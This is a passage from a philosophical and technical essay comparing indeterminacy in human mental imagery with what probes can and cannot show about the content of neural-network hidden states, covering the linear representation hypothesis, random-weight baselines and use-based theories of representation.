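This result weakens Fink's argument from hesitation, because people whose imagined ball had no colour said so once the experimenters gave them a way to. The result may not carry over to the tiger, though. Someone who says that the ball's colour was not part of the image reports no colour at all, so the content may be non-committal about colour. The dreamer did see stripes, and can rule out some numbers of stripes. People might reliably notice when they have left out a whole dimension, but not how precisely they have filled one in.

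Bigelow and colleagues also tested whether people with more vivid imaginations include more detail, using standard questionnaires and participants' own ratings. They found only a very weak association. Ullman told Scientific American about people who called their image "super vivid, like real life" but had not bothered to imagine the ball's colour. Others said they saw no image but that the ball was red.

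### When the question demands an answer

In the last of the five studies, the experimenters removed the yes-or-no question and asked participants to describe each property in their own words. Participants could have written that they hadn't thought about it, but nearly all gave detailed answers about every property. In the earlier studies, about 80 percent had said that the person's clothes were not part of their image, but in this study 99 percent described the clothes. One participant described a tight black shirt, skinny jeans with ripped cuffs, and white Converse shoes with a red streak on the sole.

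Perhaps people had complete images all along and described them accurately. In that case most of the earlier "no" answers about clothes were wrong. Ullman admits he can't rule this out, but he thinks it more likely that people imagine sparse scenes and make up the rest on request. Psychologists call this confabulation, and it also happens when people give false reasons for their decisions without realising they are false. A milder possibility is that the question leads people to imagine the scene again, this time with clothes, so they describe a real image but not the one they had before.

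The two sets of answers show that a detailed description proves little about what the speaker had imagined. Suppose the yes-or-no answers are right, so that only 20 people in every 100 had imagined any clothes. If 99 in 100 describe clothes when asked, they must include at least 79 of the 80 who had imagined none. Hearing a description should therefore change our estimate of the chance that the speaker had imagined clothes from 20 percent to at most 20/99, or about 20.2 percent.

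The same problem affects any method that has to return an answer. For instance, a probe that predicts a ball's colour from a hidden state will output a colour for every state it receives. We can learn whether the state represented a colour only if the method can return "none" and we know how often it does so by mistake.

Free-form answers can be inaccurate even when people describe a real picture. Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024) found that people who had seen pictures of scenes often used words for things that were not in them, including things that suited the general scene. Someone who has seen a kitchen, for example, may mention a kettle because kitchens have kettles. The experimenters could identify these errors because they had the pictures, but nobody can check a description of a mental image in this way.

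### Postponed calculations and postponed decisions

In the Harvard Gazette's *Cognitive scientist explains how we see what isn't real* (2026), Ullman compares imagination to lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which a computer puts off a calculation until the result is needed. You can think of "17 times 63" without working it out. Similarly, you can imagine a strawberry without picturing it as red. If someone then asks what colour it is, you will probably say red, because you know strawberries are red.

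The comparison conflates two ways for a detail to be missing. The numbers 17 and 63 determine their product, 1,071, whether or not anyone works it out. But nothing about a person knocking a ball off a table determines the ball's colour, so if you later say it was blue, you are deciding that rather than working it out. The strawberry is in between, because what you already know makes red the natural choice but doesn't force you to imagine a ripe one.

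*Explicit and implicit properties in visual mental imagery* distinguishes properties that are immediately evident in a mental image from implicit ones, which people have to work out by inspecting the image. To sort the properties of printed capital letters, the experimenters asked 16 people to describe how the letters look. They classed a property as implicit if fewer than 5 percent mentioned it, which in a group of 16 means that nobody did.

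Suppose you imagine the outline of a block capital E and someone asks how many corners it has. You may have to count, but the shape already has twelve. Every situation in the set A contains a letter with twelve corners, so the content is determinate about the number of corners even though you hadn't noticed it. But when you imagine a ball without considering its colour, A includes balls of every colour, and you won't find a particular colour by inspecting the image more closely.

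The number of stripes on the dreamed tiger could be absent from the image or only unnoticed. If the image contains each stripe separately, the dreamer could find the number by counting. If it presents the tiger only as having the usual sort of stripes, the dreamer would have to add detail to the image to get a number. The dreamer's hesitation is compatible with both possibilities, because the dreamer has not counted the stripes in either case.

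### Details people miss in a flash

If imagined details go unnoticed for the same reasons as real ones, the properties that people miss in real scenes should tend to be the ones they leave out of imagined scenes. Kosslyn suggested testing this by briefly flashing a picture at people and comparing what they report with what others report about imagined scenes. Ullman proposed the same kind of test, and bet "three nickels" that there would be little or no correlation.

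The follow-up study, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, included this test among three experiments with 3,895 people in total. The experimenters found no correlation between the properties people left out of their mental images and those they missed in briefly shown pictures. The result counts against the idea that people form complete images and then overlook parts of them as they would with a real scene.

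People can miss things because of inattention as well as short exposure. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla costume who walked through a group of basketball players. The gorilla was visible for several seconds, but the viewers were busy counting passes. Someone who thinks the detail is present but unnoticed could say that people overlook the clothes in an imagined scene because they are following the ball. To test this, experimenters could show a longer film of the scene to people who had a reason to watch the ball, and compare what they missed.

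The follow-up experiments also examined how an imagined scene develops. The main people and objects came first, along with their relative positions. Physical properties came next, and surface details such as colour and texture came last. The order stayed the same when the experimenters tried to interrupt or constrain the process. If people stop adding detail once the scene is good enough, this order would explain why imagined scenes usually include sizes and positions but not clothes.

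Ullman compares imagining a scene to making a video game. A designer who needs a person to knock a ball off a table first creates objects with sizes and positions, which are enough to work out where the ball will land. The computer can turn the scene into a picture afterwards, but it doesn't have to. On this view, someone imagining the scene can correctly answer questions about the ball's path without having formed anything like a picture of it.

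Kosslyn told Scientific American that the earlier results were not surprising, because plenty of evidence already suggested that people build up images over time. In his theory, people generate an overall shape first and add details as they need them. A defender of mental pictures can therefore accept that images start out sparse, so the order of construction doesn't show whether images are picture-like, though it does make it less likely that they are complete from the start. Anyone who holds that the image is complete and that people become aware of its parts in a fixed order would have to explain why this order has so little to do with what people notice in a quick look at a real scene.

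Another experiment suggests that imagination has a very small capacity. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), people could easily imagine the path of one ball after it disappeared from view, but they couldn't keep track of two at once. This is weak evidence that the missing detail is absent, since people who can't keep two imagined balls moving seem unlikely to fill their images with shirts and shoes they never notice. The evidence is weak because imagining a ball's movement may take more effort than imagining a shirt on someone, and the limit may apply to following an image rather than forming it.

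### Impossible rooms

A complete image of a room would give everything a location. If a story described an impossible arrangement, a reader with a complete image should have trouble fitting it in. In *Blind spots in the mind's eye* (2025), Arslan and Kominsky tested whether people notice such arrangements.

The experimenters began with a riddle. A brown cow is lying on a country road. The street lights are off, the moon isn't out and the sky is cloudy. A truck approaches with its headlights off, but the driver sees the cow from far away and avoids it. The solution is that it is daytime. The experimenters asked 38 people to imagine the scene as vividly as they could, then asked whether they had imagined each of nine features. On average, people reported imagining 4.87 of them, or 54 percent, and nobody reported all nine. The average may be slightly too low, because answering "yes" opened a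 box asking for a description, which gave impatient participants a reason to answer "no".

Almost everyone (35 of the 38) reported imagining a time of day, and many imagined night. Of the 16 who imagined daylight or twilight, 7 could explain how the driver saw the cow, compared with 1 of the other 22. The number of features people imagined made no difference.

The people who pictured night had included the time of day in their image and noticed it, since they reported it when asked. But they did not notice that the story never says it is night, and they treated a detail they had added as part of the story. Someone can therefore know what is in an image without knowing which parts they were free to change.

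Arslan and Kominsky then used two stories that each contained a contradiction. In one, a woman gets up from a couch, looks at her cat, closes a window and sits down again, but the positions of the couch and the window are inconsistent. In the other, a man looks out of a window and squints because the sun is in his eyes. Later his cat, on a windowsill on the opposite side of the room, casts a long shadow onto the floor, which puts the sun on both sides of the house at once. Participants spent at least a minute imagining the story. The experimenters asked them whether anything about it was strange, then told them it contained an error and asked them to find it.

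*Incoherent mental imagery*, a later conference abstract, describes larger experiments of the same kind. In one story, an open door is ten steps across from a window, and later a couch is in the same place.

| Story | People who found the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Couch and window, Arslan and Kominsky | 7 of 15 |
| Couch and window, repeated with memory and attention checks | 9 of 30 |
| Sun on both sides, Arslan and Kominsky | 2 of 15 |
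| Sun on both sides, repeated with a memory test | 2 of 23 |
| Explicit descriptions, *Incoherent mental imagery* | 35 of 100 |
| More indirect descriptions, *Incoherent mental imagery* | 11 percent |

Poor memory doesn't explain the failures. In the repeat of the sun story, 20 of the 40 participants answered all eight questions about the text correctly, and 18 of those 20 still missed the contradiction. Some participants saw a map of the house and had to mark where the sun was. None of these 17 people chose the correct option, and 13 chose the same side. But the correct option was that the text "does not provide the information necessary", which is an awkward way to describe a text that gives two incompatible answers. The map results may therefore slightly understate people's ability to notice the contradiction.

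In the larger experiments, it made no difference whether participants were told to imagine the scene vividly, read carefully, take a character's point of view or look down from above. Participants rated their images as vivid, with averages between 3.93 and 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, but those who reported more vivid images were no better at finding the error.

Arslan and Kominsky suggest that people imagine separate patches of a scene, which together give the impression of an organised whole. The relations between patches may then be missing, even if each patch is quite detailed. This also helps explain why people did so badly with positions here, when positions were among the details they most reliably included in the ball scene. The position of a person relative to a ball is a single relation at the centre of the action, but to find the misplaced sun, a reader has to combine two passages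 from different parts of a roughly 200-word story.

However, the failures are compatible with images that are fully detailed at every moment. A reader might imagine the sun on one side in full detail, then move it to the other side when the cat's shadow appears. Each image would be consistent, and the reader would miss only the change. The experiments do count against a single complete scene that stays the same while the reader adds to it.

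### Looking for detail that nobody reports

Someone who never imagined the ball's colour and someone who imagined it without noticing would both say that it wasn't part of their image. From more reports of this kind, we can learn which details people think they imagined and how their answers change with the question, but we can't distinguish these two cases. The psychologist and philosopher Jorge Morales told Scientific American something similar and suggested looking for more objective evidence.

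One of his suggestions uses the fact that people's pupils respond to the brightness of what they imagine. Experimenters could ask people to imagine a lamp, measure their pupils, and ask whether the lamp was on. To test for unnoticed detail, they would need to measure pupils before mentioning whether the lamp was on, then focus on people who say their image didn't include this. If these people's pupils had already responded as if the lamp were on or off, and the response predicted their answer when forced to choose, this would be good evidence that the detail was there before they noticed it. If their earlier pupil size was unrelated to their answers, that would fit the view that they decided when asked, although the measurement might also be too crude to detect a faint image.

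Morales also mentions priming, in which imagining something affects how people judge what they see next. If a person who denies having imagined any colour recognises a red patch more quickly than a blue one, and later says that the ball was red, we should suspect that the imagined ball was already red. To support this inference, experimenters would have to check that people who had not imagined the scene find both patches equally easy to recognise, and rule out that seeing the red patch led to the answer.

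Brain imaging might provide the most direct evidence, but it would bring back the disagreement over Sperling's letters. About 4 percent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report that they cannot voluntarily form mental images. *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia* notes that their visual cortex can still become active during imagery tasks, and proposes that conscious imagery needs some further process. So if a scanner found signs of red in the brain of someone who reported no colour, a supporter of Not Known could call the red an unnoticed part of the image, and an opponent could say that it never became part of the image. They could still agree that something in the brain had favoured red before anyone asked about the ball.

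## The view that a hidden state's position gives its content

Researchers can copy every number in a network's hidden state exactly, whereas brain scanners record brain activity only coarsely. Many of these researchers try to work out what a hidden state represents from its position in the space of possible states.

There is a good argument that a hidden state's position must give its content. The marks of a drawing have content only within a system of depiction. In a network, the closest thing to such a system is the set of weights, the numbers that later layers use to compute with the hidden state. The weights normally stay the same after training. If two inputs produce exactly the same hidden states at some layer, every later layer will compute the same results for both. So within one trained network, any difference in content that affects what the network does requires a difference in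 position.

This argument doesn't show which positions stand for what, and it would be just as sound if many differences in position stood for nothing. Researchers have a more specific proposal about how positions correspond to contents.

### Directions

The proposal is that properties correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's popularity partly to a 2013 discovery about networks that assign each word a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Moving a fixed distance in a fixed direction therefore took a male word to its female counterpart.

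In 2022, Elhage and colleagues stated the general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions. A feature here can be any property of the input, such as its language or its mood. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then spread quickly, and Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using it in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, but some discoveries count against it, such as the finding that the days of the week lie around a circle in some language models. The weak form covers only some features, and it is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one feature, one model, one place in the model and one set of data.

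How accurately information can be recovered from a hidden state depends heavily on the choice of feature. In one study, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and tried to recover the board from its hidden states. They could tell black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When they instead tried to identify which discs belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The states were equally exact in both cases, but they corresponded closely to only one way of describing the board.

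Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer an explanation of why features should correspond to directions in a hidden state. A language model chooses its next word by giving each word in its vocabulary a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final hidden state. If the score for "red" is w·h, where h is that state, then only the position of h along w affects the score, whatever the rest of the text is about. The parts of the model that carry information from one word's hidden state to another's also use weighted sums. Saurez and colleagues infer that any feature the model passes on in this way must occupy the same directions in every context.

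The idea was tested on a small network trained to do division in a number system that wraps around to 0 after 96. Its last stage was a small nonlinear network instead of the usual weighted sum. The full network was right about 95 percent of the time, but a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states was right only about 20 percent of the time. In some runs the numbers happened to form a circle, and the linear classifier succeeded in those runs too. So a network can do a task well even if a weighted sum can't decode its hidden states, as long as no part of the network needs to decode them that way.

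Another test compared the direction for a name such as "France" with hidden states for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", separately for each of the units that move information between words in the language model Llama 3 8B. In 91.5 percent of these units, country names matched phrases about the same country better than phrases about other countries. The figure was 97.6 percent for animals and 86 percent for cartoon characters. This is good evidence that the directions don't just reflect the wording used to find them.

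The theoretical argument assumes that a weighted sum can recover the feature in every context, so it can't establish this for any particular feature. A weighted sum also gives a number even for sentences that don't mention the feature. Saurez and colleagues count a feature as present when the position along its direction is above a threshold. This allows for states that lack the feature, but the argument from weighted sums doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

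### What a probe calculates

To find a direction for colour, researchers can collect hidden states from sentences about red cars and blue cars, label them, and train a probe. A linear probe has a weight for each coordinate of the state. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p(red | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

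The logistic function turns the total into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a total of 0 and approaches 1 for large positive totals and 0 for large negative ones. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to red cars and low ones to blue cars. The researchers then test the probe on states it wasn't trained on.

Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions from accurate probes than others do. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats high accuracy as a sign that the hidden states encode some information, such as how many brackets are still open, whether or not the model uses it. *LUMOS* (2026) goes further by using the average probability that a probe gives to correct answers to measure how much knowledge a model retains. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a probe for truth can detect whether a model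 believes a statement. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probe predicts whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model would lead it to the right answer.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) supports only the most modest of these readings. An accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from the states, so the states correlate with that property. As with the car in the driveway, they may do so without representing it.

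Sometimes the same correlation can be found without the network. Researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from the hidden states of a chatbot, and took their success as evidence that the chatbot builds a model of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using only combinations of words and letters from the same conversations did almost as well. The conversations came from chatbots playing users with a given attribute, so the wording revealed the attribute. The chatbot may still have a model of its user, but the accuracy of the original probes doesn't show that it does.

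### A car of no stated colour

Suppose the first coordinate of a network's hidden state, h₁, is near +1 for red cars and near −1 for blue cars. A probe trained on these states uses only h₁, with a weight of 4 and no constant, so p(red) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4h₁)). We then give the network two sentences about cars that don't mention colour.

| Sentence | First coordinate | Probe's probability of red |
|---|---|---|
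| The red car stopped. | 1 | 0.98 |
| The blue car stopped. | −1 | 0.02 |
| The car stopped. | 0 | 0.50 |
| The car stopped outside the casino. | 0.3 | 0.77 |

We would expect the score of 0.50 if the network's content is non-committal about colour, but also if the network represents an even chance of red and blue, as it might after the sentence "The car was red or blue, and nobody knew which". These contents differ, because only the second rules out a green car. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that when a probe classifies statements as true or false, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't distinguish true statements from false ones in that part of the space. Likewise, our probe might give 0.50 because the network represents the first car as green, on a coordinate that the probe ignores.

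The score of 0.77 is harder to interpret. The network might have filled in red by default, just as Boggess's program put the fly below the shelf by default. It might represent red as likely but not certain. Or the score might have nothing to do with colour. Saurez and colleagues note that a language model has far more words than coordinates, so the directions for different words can't all be at right angles to one another. Suppose that representing a car as expensive moves the state one unit along the direction (0.3, 0.95, 0, ...), which adds 0.3 to the first coordinate. If the network represents cars outside casinos as expensive, the probe will output 0.77 even though nothing in the network concerns the car's colour.

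The figure of 0.77 depends heavily on how researchers trained the probe, which is a reason not to treat it as the network's own degree of confidence. Most training methods penalise large weights. With a milder penalty, the weight might be 8 instead of 4, and the same hidden state would score 0.92. The score also depends on the mix of training examples. If the training set had three red cars for every blue one, the constant would typically rise by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, and a car at 0 would then score 0.75. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out more generally that converting a total to a number between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability.

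If the probe were well calibrated, 77 percent of the states for which it output 0.77 would come from red cars. The researchers would then have a sound estimate, like the forecaster with the unreliable thermometer, but it wouldn't follow that the hidden state represents a 77 percent chance of red.

Real networks produce the same puzzle. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes for gender, race, religion and age on six language models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one marker, such as "man" and "woman". Every probe separated the pairs almost perfectly. They also measured the position of neutral sentences, which use words like "person" in the same contexts. The median distance of these sentences from the midpoint between the two groups was 0.26, where 1 is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of either group. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B it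 was 0.30, the same as in our example of the car outside the casino.

For religion in two of the models, the neutral sentences were at about 1.1. If position alone gave content, these models would represent a person of no stated religion as having one of the two religions at least as clearly as someone whose religion the sentence names. A default is unlikely to be stronger than an explicit statement, so some other difference probably moved the neutral sentences, perhaps just the missing adjective. The probes' near-perfect scores on the marked sentences did not reveal this.

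Defenders of the position view can reply that a probe with only two answers is the wrong test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three probes, for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, and combined their outputs into probabilities for the three classes. Their "neither" statements include some with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, they found a third kind of signal, distinct from the signals for true and false. Two-answer probes often confidently classified the "neither" statements as true or false.

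A third probe could test for cars of unstated colour. If it succeeded, silence about colour and an even chance could have different positions even if both were at 0 on the first coordinate. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, since it reports that invented words with a broad sense stay underspecified in a model's hidden states. But a signal that accompanies openness may not represent it. For example, a probe trained on statements about Staakess could succeed by detecting unfamiliar names.

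### Random networks and linear readouts

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that an accurate probe doesn't show that the network has organised its states around the feature, because a probe can also be accurate on a large enough network with random weights.

Imagine that each coordinate of a hidden state is a randomly chosen function of a picture. None of these functions tracks the position of a dolphin in the picture. But if the position depends smoothly enough on the picture, some weighted average over all possible random functions equals it exactly:

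z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here z(x) is the dolphin's position in picture x, ψ_ω is a random function and β(ω) is its weight. A network with d coordinates contains a sample of d such functions, and a weighted average of the sample approximates the full average. If no function exceeds K in size and the mean squared weight is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, which halves when d doubles. A linear probe also calculates a weighted average of coordinates, so a probe can accurately calculate the dolphin's position from a wide enough random network, even though the network has learned nothing about dolphins.

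Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which the factors that generated the input account for most of the variation in the hidden states. They measure fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. An ordinary probe has a high forward fit if it predicts the factors well from the states. For example, a state might have ten independent coordinates that vary equally, of which two are the factors and eight are unrelated to them. The forward fit is then 1, but the factors predict only a fifth of the variation in the states.

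They propose three further tests:

- Reverse predictivity measures how well the factors predict the hidden states. Twelve factors can't account for more variation than there is in the twelve directions along which the states vary most, so this sets a ceiling for the score.
- Spectral concentration measures whether those main directions of variation are themselves linear functions of the factors.
- Generalisation to new conditions measures whether a probe trained on one kind of input also works on another.

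To check the tests, they ran a simulation in which they knew the right answer. They took pairs of numbers, scrambled each pair with 256 random cosine waves, and fed the results into small networks. Some networks kept their random weights, while others learned to recover the original pair. The results for networks with 1,024 coordinates were:

| Network | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | near 1 | about 0.2 |
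| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Random networks reached a forward fit of nearly 1 with only about 100 coordinates. When the states of the network trained with a penalty are plotted, the original square of number pairs appears as a flat sheet, and two directions contain 99.6 percent of the variation. In the random network, the sheet is bent like a saddle. A probe can recover the pair from either sheet because it doesn't use the direction in which the second one bends.

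The forward fit for real networks is more informative than this suggests. Kutluozen and colleagues tested six pretrained vision models on simple computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. They drew each scene in two styles, one set underwater and one in the Wild West, and tried to recover twelve numbers for the figures' positions. In the table, the second number in each cell is for the same model with random weights. Transfer is the correlation between the true positions and those predicted by a probe trained on the other style.

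| Model | Forward fit | Reverse fit | Share of ceiling | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
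| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Random weights explain part of the probes' success, but training raises the reverse fit roughly seven- to elevenfold and, for every model except CLIP, greatly improves transfer between styles. Even with training, the positions account for at most 38 percent of what they could. Among the three sizes of DINOv3, the larger models have a higher forward fit and a lower reverse fit, so a probe can work better even when the positions account for a smaller share of the variation.

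Language models show a similar effect of training. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes for 164 concepts had a median accuracy of 65 percent on an untrained model and 99.8 percent on the first version saved during training. Accuracy had almost no room to rise after that, so it couldn't be used to track later changes in how the model handled these concepts.

Kutluozen and colleagues say that a low score on their tests rules out a linear world model but a high score doesn't establish one. On pictures of a single object against a plain background, DINOv3 had a reverse fit of 0.67 with random weights and 0.11 when pretrained. The raw pixels scored 0.84. The object's size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels in these pictures, so a random network can score highly by staying close to its input. The tests can also miss a feature that lies along a curve or accounts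 for little variation. In two of six comparisons on standard picture sets, a different way of turning the factors into numbers changed whether the pretrained or the random network had the better reverse fit.

The experiment has two further limits as evidence about what a state leaves open. First, the reverse fit measures how much of the vehicle varies with a factor, which can differ greatly from how much the factor matters to the content. Moving the decimal point in a printed price, for example, changes very little of the ink but greatly changes the price. Second, every scene in the experiment gives every animal a position. A perfect score would therefore show that states for animals in known places form a flat sheet, but not what a point on that sheet means when the input doesn't give a position.

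### Content from relations alone

Every probe depends on someone to label its examples. A more ambitious version of the position view is meant to work without this outside interpreter. It holds that a state gets its content from its relations to all the other states the system can be in.

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) reaches this idea by considering consciousness. One program can open a string of zeros and ones as a picture, and another can play it as music, so the string alone doesn't settle what it represents. Lässig thinks conscious brain states can't be ambiguous in this way. If experience depends only on the brain, the brain state of someone who sees a red square couldn't equally be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I once we know the representation R. This is about 3.3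 bits for ten equally likely interpretations and zero if only one interpretation fits.

To test whether relations can reduce ambiguity, Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which was which from the weights on their incoming connections. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate how similar the weights of each pair of output neurons are, which gives a ten-by-ten table.
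2. Average the tables of five networks whose neurons have known labels, to make a reference table.
3. Try all 3,628,800 orders of the shuffled neurons and choose the one that best matches the reference.

Guessing would identify 10 percent of the neurons. The method identified 38 percent in networks with standard training and 100 percent in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so a network's accuracy doesn't determine how ambiguous its neurons are by this measure.

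Accuracy depended heavily on the number of relations. With only two neurons, the method did no better than chance, because each neuron is exactly as similar to the other as the other is to it. Accuracy relative to guessing rose steadily as Lässig included more neurons. Our example has the same problem as the two-neuron case. If red cars were at −1 and blue cars at +1, the distances between all the states would be unchanged. Only further relations could determine which end is red, for instance if the states for red cars are also close to those for fire engines.

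The experiment probably does not remove the outside interpreter. Lässig argues that the method discovers structure instead of imposing it, since a reference table made from one network design also works for others. The table's success on other designs is good evidence that networks trained on digits share a structure. But the labels in the table came from people who knew which neuron stood for which digit. Someone with a single network's table and nothing to compare it with would have no reason to call one of the neurons "seven".

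Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity given a context, such as the kind of network and the data it was trained on, but argues that relations can reveal the context too. For networks trained with dropout, a classifier was 99.8 percent accurate at identifying whether the training pictures showed digits or clothing. That classifier also learned from labelled examples, so the same problem arises for the context. The experiment also examined connection weights, not hidden states. Lässig treats the weights as a stable substitute for patterns of activity in these simple networks and recommends studying activity directly.

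The connection to consciousness depends on the assumption that brain states alone determine the contents of experience. If they do, those states must have unambiguous contents. Lässig presents unambiguous content as a necessary but probably not sufficient condition for consciousness, and doesn't claim that networks trained on digits are conscious. Philosophers who think that a state's content depends partly on its causes or its evolutionary history can reject the assumption.

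Content can be unambiguous without being detailed. Lässig's example is peripheral vision, where experience lacks detail but the brain state has the definite content "indeterminate peripheral presence". This fits the distinction between ambiguity and openness, and it works well for broad properties, such as something being present at the edge of your vision.

The view works less well for non-committal content. If the network represents the car outside the casino as having an indeterminate colour, the indeterminacy is one more thing it has to represent, and it would presumably also have to represent the make, age and owner as indeterminate. A sentence leaves all these open by not mentioning them. Lässig could say that a hidden state does the same when its relations to other states don't favour any particular colour. But a state that is equally close to those for red cars and those for blue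 cars could also represent an even chance of the two colours, or a purple car.

The experiment doesn't test this, because each of the ten neurons stands for a specific digit. An extension could add an eleventh output for digits too smudged to identify, and test whether its relations to the other ten identify it in new networks. Success would show that relations can identify openness when the training data labels it. But the ordinary text used to train a language model doesn't label a car's colour as open when it leaves the colour out.

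## The view that use decides what a hidden state represents

According to a rival to the position view, a property of a hidden state carries content only if later processing in the network uses it. Similarly, a stick figure's ink colour carries no content because viewers don't interpret it.

The state for the car outside the casino has 0.3 on h₁, the coordinate that separates red cars (+1) from blue ones (−1). Later layers might add 2h₁ to the score for the word "red" and subtract 2h₁ from the score for "blue". Other things being equal, "red" would then score 1.2 higher than "blue", which in a language model makes it about 3.3 times as likely (e^1.2). Alternatively, later layers might respond to h₁ only when it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. In that case 0.3, like 0, would have no effect.

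The hidden state is identical in the two networks, so a probe would give a 0.77 probability of red for both. On the use view, though, the state represents the car as probably red in the network with the weighted sum and represents nothing about the car's colour in the network with the cut-off.

The weighted sum has an awkward consequence for this view. The 0.3 may be only a side effect of the car being expensive, but later layers process 0.3 the same way whatever produced it, so the network would still lean toward red by accident.

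### Why correlation is not enough

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a problem from Jerry Fodor to argue that correlation can't determine content. Suppose a state normally responds to dogs, but a horse in poor light also activates it. The state might misrepresent the horse as a dog, or it might correctly represent "a dog or a badly lit horse". The state correlates with the broader category at least as well as with dogs. So if correlation determined content, every mistake would count as an accurate but unspecific representation, and we would find indeterminate content wherever a network makes errors.

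Landau and Keren think the solution depends partly on what later parts of the system are set up to do with the state. This could mean what those parts do now or what their history shaped them to do. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person. Theories that base content on evolutionary history imply that the duplicate's brain states at first represent nothing. According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this but thinks the duplicate's states can acquire content as it learns from feedback. On Shea's view, training could likewise give content to a network's states. A network with random weights has no such history, even if a probe can decode a dolphin's position from its states.

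Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something:

- The state carries information about that thing.
- The system can exploit the information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to that thing.
- The state plays a causal part in producing this behaviour.

When someone navigates by a map of Toronto, the map meets these conditions for representing the city's streets. The behaviour need not succeed. Someone who always lines up the map's compass the wrong way will get lost, but they still have a map of Toronto. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had available. Nothing the traveller does relates to the ink supply, so Yetman concludes that the map doesn't represent it.

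This conclusion requires more than Yetman officially claims. Yetman is neutral about whether the conditions are necessary, and if they are merely sufficient, a state that fails to meet them may still have content. To conclude that a hidden state doesn't represent colour, we need the stronger claim that information carries content only if the system can exploit it. Even on that claim, a state can represent colour before anything has used it. For example, a network may represent a car as red before anyone asks about the colour.

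### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned similar ideas into experiments. For Harding, the vehicle is the whole pattern of hidden states that a network produces across the inputs of a task. The pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
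- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a hidden state in the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

A probe's success on new inputs is enough to show that hidden states carry information. A single hidden state carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and Harding measures the amount by how certain the probe's output is. When our probe gives the red car a 0.98 probability of being red, 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain. The remaining uncertainty is 0.78 bits for the car outside the casino and 1 bit, the maximum for two colours, for the car at 0. By this measure, the casino state carries some information about colour even though the text gives none.

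To test whether a network uses information about a property, an experimenter changes a hidden state so that probes predict the property with less certainty. For the red car, this could mean moving h₁ from 1 to 0. Nobody knows exactly how later layers decode colour, so the change should increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Probes for other properties, such as the car's make, should give nearly the same output as before. If the network's performance then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.

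The clause about what we would expect rules out some misleading results. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives 99 percent probability to "is" and 1 percent to "are". Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring the two closer to 50 percent each. If the model gives 99 percent to "was" and 1 percent to "were" after the intervention, its performance may drop, but it still treats the subject as singular, and the experimenter has probably changed the tense instead.

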